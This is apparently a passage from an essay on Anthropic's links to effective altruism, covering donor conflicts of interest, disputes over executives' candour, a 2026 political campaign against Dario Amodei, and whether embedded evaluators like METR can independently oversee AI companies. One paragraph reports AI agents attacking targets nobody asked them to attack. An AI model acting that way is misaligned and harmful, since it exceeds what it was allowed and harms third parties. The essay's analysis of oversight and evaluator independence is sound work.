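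Many EA-linked groups test AI models for dangerous abilities, rate companies' safety practices or campaign for regulation. If these groups come to depend on donors whose fortunes consist of Anthropic shares, they will have a reason to go easy on Anthropic. Even without any threat from a donor, a director who hopes for a grant next year can leave the harshest paragraph out of a report. Groups that hold Anthropic shares, or whose funders do, also stand to lose money from any law that slows the company down. Donors could remove this second incentive by selling their shares before giving, but the groups would still want to keep them happy.

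How much the conflict matters depends on the recipient's work. A charity that distributes malaria nets rarely has to judge AI companies, so Anthropic money would hardly compromise it. Amodei's 2009 donation went to a charity of this kind. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its total grants for 2025 as $418 million, so health programmes alone could absorb much more money. But if Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) is right that EA money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, more of it will reach the research and advocacy groups where the conflict matters. The founders have not named their recipients, so Torres's forecast of a windfall for the movement is plausible but premature.

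Coefficient Giving adopted its new name partly to show that it now works with many donors, and Anthropic's newly rich staff are obvious people to approach. If it wants their money, it will find it harder to fund Anthropic's fiercest opponents, even if nobody ever raises the subject.

Effective altruists reply, with good examples, that many of Anthropic's harshest critics come from their own ranks. Tallinn, who led the first funding round, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling on all AI laboratories, including the one he part-owned, to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, was active in EA before she began campaigning against the laboratories, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who is closer to the rationalists than to EA, wrote two days after the share filing that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger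 quite a lot". These disagreements count against the view of some Trump officials that EA and Anthropic are one bloc.

The examples show that EA ties don't silence everyone, but they are weaker evidence about organisations. Tallinn is rich enough to say what he likes, and a blogger with his own readers risks less than a research group with salaries to pay. The self-censorship critics fear would also be hard to detect, since groups don't publish the drafts they decided to soften. Groups could make it easier to check for by disclosing gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff and keeping those donors out of decisions about what to publish.

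Most of the money has also yet to arrive. According to Pollard, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Effective altruists therefore wrote the criticism they now cite before their organisations had much Anthropic money to lose.

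## What Amodei says about the EA label, and who disputes it

Amodei has said very little in public about whether he is an effective altruist. Most of the statements people quote on the subject come from his sister Daniela, a colleague, or reporters summarizing his views. This became a problem for him in September 2026, when allies of Donald Trump began calling him one of the movement's founders and he had few statements of his own to cite in response.

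### Who said what about the label

The FTX collapse made the question of Amodei's ties to effective altruism awkward for Anthropic, because Bankman-Fried had led its second funding round. Amodei's later account of limiting Bankman-Fried's power shows how he judged Bankman-Fried as an investor, but not whether he had shared his philosophy.

The most quoted statements appeared in a March 2025 *Wired* article about Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that she was not the expert on effective altruism. She said "I don't identify with that terminology" and that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document describing how Claude should behave, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*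 (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites both remarks as examples of Anthropic's effort to distance itself from the movement.

Neither woman was speaking for Dario Amodei, and the accounts of his own position come from reporters. Scribner, drawing on *Time* magazine's reporting, writes that neither Dario nor Daniela has identified as an effective altruist. Curi and Caputo go further, writing that he has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. But the *Vanity Fair* profile they link to contains no such denial, and its writer describes him as an effective altruist until Bankman-Fried's fall.

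The *Time* and *Vanity Fair* accounts could both be true. *Time*'s account is about what Amodei has said in public. A single interview in which he called himself an effective altruist would refute it, but nobody seems to have produced one. *Vanity Fair*'s is about whether he was one, which depends on the definition. If pledging a tenth of one's income and choosing charities based on evidence is enough, he qualified early on.

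Dating the end to the FTX scandal is harder to support, because it implies that he had previously identified with EA. In 2016, six years before the scandal gave anyone a reason to back away, Karnofsky described his housemates as sympathetic to EA but not closely involved. They probably included Amodei, which suggests that his attachment was looser. *Time*'s narrower account is therefore safer.

### The dispute over candour in 2025

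Effective altruists were among those who objected to the *Wired* quotations. They accepted that the Amodeis could decline the label, but complained that readers of the article would think Anthropic and the movement had little to do with each other, when the connections were numerous and easy to check. They listed Dario's pledge and guest post, his advice to Open Philanthropy, the early investors and the trustees. Askell herself was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Many early and senior employees had also called themselves effective altruists or worked for EA organisations.

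The critics thought it would have been easy to answer honestly that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles. Some said that if the company was evasive about something so easy to verify, they would trust it less when more was at stake.

Some of the evidence on their list was weaker. They counted Anthropic's decision to hire someone to lead work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and a company value about achieving the best long-run outcomes for humanity. These show that people at Anthropic and in EA share some concerns, but plenty of people with no connection to EA also want to benefit humanity.

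Anthropic's defenders replied, among other things, that the ties were old. Dario's donation through GiveWell dated from 2009 and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI from 2017, which left ample time to drift away from the movement. The critics answered that a person who has drifted away can say so and explain what changed.

Another reply was that *Wired* had printed only a few words from each woman, and that journalists tend to choose the most awkward ones. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said the quotations were misleading in isolation. The employee thought EA had influenced Anthropic far more than it had influenced almost any other large company, though far less than EA organisations, but still wished the company would be less evasive about the connection.

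The defenders' best point was that declining to identify with a movement is different from denying a history with it, but this applies to only one of Daniela Amodei's three remarks. When she said she did not identify with the term, she was describing herself, and outsiders cannot easily contradict her. Her remark that she was not the expert sounds too modest from someone married to a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, but it may be literally true. Calling the term outdated was a factual claim, and a poor one, since the Centre for Effective Altruism was still using it and one of Anthropic's trustees was running that organisation.

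One critic also quoted a personal web page from 2017 on which Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky said they were excited about effective altruism. Other effective altruists thought it unfair to use a private page against her. At most, the page shows that her view, or her willingness to state it, had changed in eight years.

The critics are therefore partly right that Daniela Amodei and Askell were not candid, since both said less than they knew. The criticism applies less to Dario, whom the critics did not quote, although as chief executive he could have given a fuller account himself.

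### Amodei on "doomerism"

Amodei's own writing covers a related subject, how people should talk about the dangers of AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used the language of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he thought was bound to cause a backlash.

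The passage does not name effective altruism. Amodei also writes in it that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, and a reader could place effective altruists in either group.

Amodei does reject a way of thinking that critics often attribute to the movement, in which human extinction would be so bad that nearly any measure that makes it less likely can seem justified. He writes that it is easy to say no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, but that in practice this attitude leads to backlash. He wanted narrow rules with as little burden as possible, and stronger evidence of danger before governments did more. He was similarly cautious when choosing a charity in 2009. But he also saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be needed, so he differed from more alarmed writers mainly over timing and evidence.

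Some of those writers took offence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads "doomerism" as a slur and accuses Amodei of posing as the sensible middle between two sides that are not equally wrong. Others objected that Amodei had lumped the sensationalists together with people who had reached a high estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by careful reasoning.

By September 2026 Amodei himself was calling on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, had attacked targets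 that nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons concern events of the previous few months, and a reader can accept them without any view on charity or the moral weight of future generations.

### The Trump allies' campaign

Trump rejected such warnings within days, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax." His officials focused on effective altruism. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had been feuding with Anthropic, as saying that effective altruists' "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm" the US military. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" was part of the same campaign. As quoted, these men attacked a movement but gave no evidence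 about Amodei's own part in it.

A memo circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo lists Amodei among the people who "built" the EA network, names his sister, and calls the family's ties to her husband's former foundation "The Anthropic knot".

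The family ties are real, though Curi and Caputo's summary wrongly implies that Open Philanthropy was devoted only to AI safety.

The claim that Amodei built the network is an exaggeration. He was an early supporter who gave money and signed a pledge, and an influential adviser to a foundation, but he is not known to have founded or run any EA organisation. The best evidence for the memo's version is his advice, because Karnofsky relied on it when deciding how much priority to give AI, and Open Philanthropy became the best-known funder of AI safety.

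Other charges in the memo rest only on association. Its author brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but Curi and Caputo point out that he does not tie them directly to Amodei. Only the last has a visible link to Amodei's company, through its work on model welfare, and studying whether an AI system has interests is very different from granting it rights. The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried, whose investment in Anthropic does not connect Amodei to the fraud at FTX.

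Like Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had asked for a slower pace. Curi and Caputo's sources say Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird". This suggests that the hostility was partly personal and partisan, and that the EA label was a convenient way to express it.

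Effective altruism is an easy target for Republicans. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, three quarters were white and the average age was about 32. A Democratic donor disliked the movement too, and told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The donor had invested in an AI company and so had money at stake.

The campaign against EA may not have worked. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll cannot show whether the attacks on EA affected that figure.

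### How Amodei and Anthropic responded

Curi and Caputo cite a post in which Amodei promoted the benefits of AI. In November he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes a short account of his motives. He writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He says he joined the AI field in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to speed up that work. He quickly understood that the technology would also bring serious risks, he writes, and became involved in research on them "as early as 2016".

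This account does not mention effective altruism, and its dates are somewhat late. Amodei was already discussing AI risk with Karnofsky and MIRI in 2013, and his school friend remembers his worries going back to 2007. The account also leaves out the years in which he and the movement's leading funder worked on AI risk together, an omission of the kind effective altruists had complained about in 2025. A few autobiographical sentences cannot include everything, however, and the medical motive fits his career in biology.

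Anthropic's lawyers warned investors about Amodei's public standing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*, reported the warning on 26 October, the day the company filed for its share offering. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone expected serious harm. It is even weaker evidence about EA, because a chief executive's reputation can suffer for many reasons. Curi and Caputo had called the attacks a worrying prospect for investors, but the offering still raised a record sum.

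### METR and the independence of evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* also led to a more detailed argument about EA ties. Its first proposal was that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this. He gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, as an example of an evaluator, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

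Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial links are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges values this access in the millions of dollars. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having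 no proof.

Gyges also makes two objections that are more serious, because they would apply even if METR's staff had no ties to EA. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. And Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away, because their power comes from the law. Both objections count against Amodei's comparison with banking.

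Gyges overreaches in places. Gyges compares the arrangement to hiring an auditor with an executive who had married the client's sister, but Karnofsky was an executive of Open Philanthropy, not of METR. Gyges also calls the banking comparison a malicious lie, but Amodei wrote only that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, and in the same essay he asked governments to require other companies to accept such evaluators.

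A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others. Using more than one evaluator makes the scheme rely less on METR's independence. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can meet the rule on shares even though Moskovitz, who provided some of the money for its past funding, invested in Anthropic himself.

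By then Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The administration whose allies were attacking Amodei had therefore endorsed a version of his first proposal.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman maps the links between AI companies, EA-linked funders and these evaluators, and finds that people move freely among all three. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI, for a Georgetown research centre with EA funding and for Longview Philanthropy, an EA-linked grantmaker. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those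 companies. He anticipates the objection that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but argues that the structure still gives outsiders a reason for doubt.

Bak-Coleman holds METR to its own policy on conflicts of interest. The policy has staff list every potential conflict among the people working on an assessment and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the result "materially less". He thinks many would. His map supports his point about public confidence, which an evaluator needs as much as technical skill. But it shows ties between organisations, while METR's test applies to the individuals on a particular assessment. To settle whether its reviews of Anthropic pass that test, METR would have to publish who worked on each one and what ties they had to the company.
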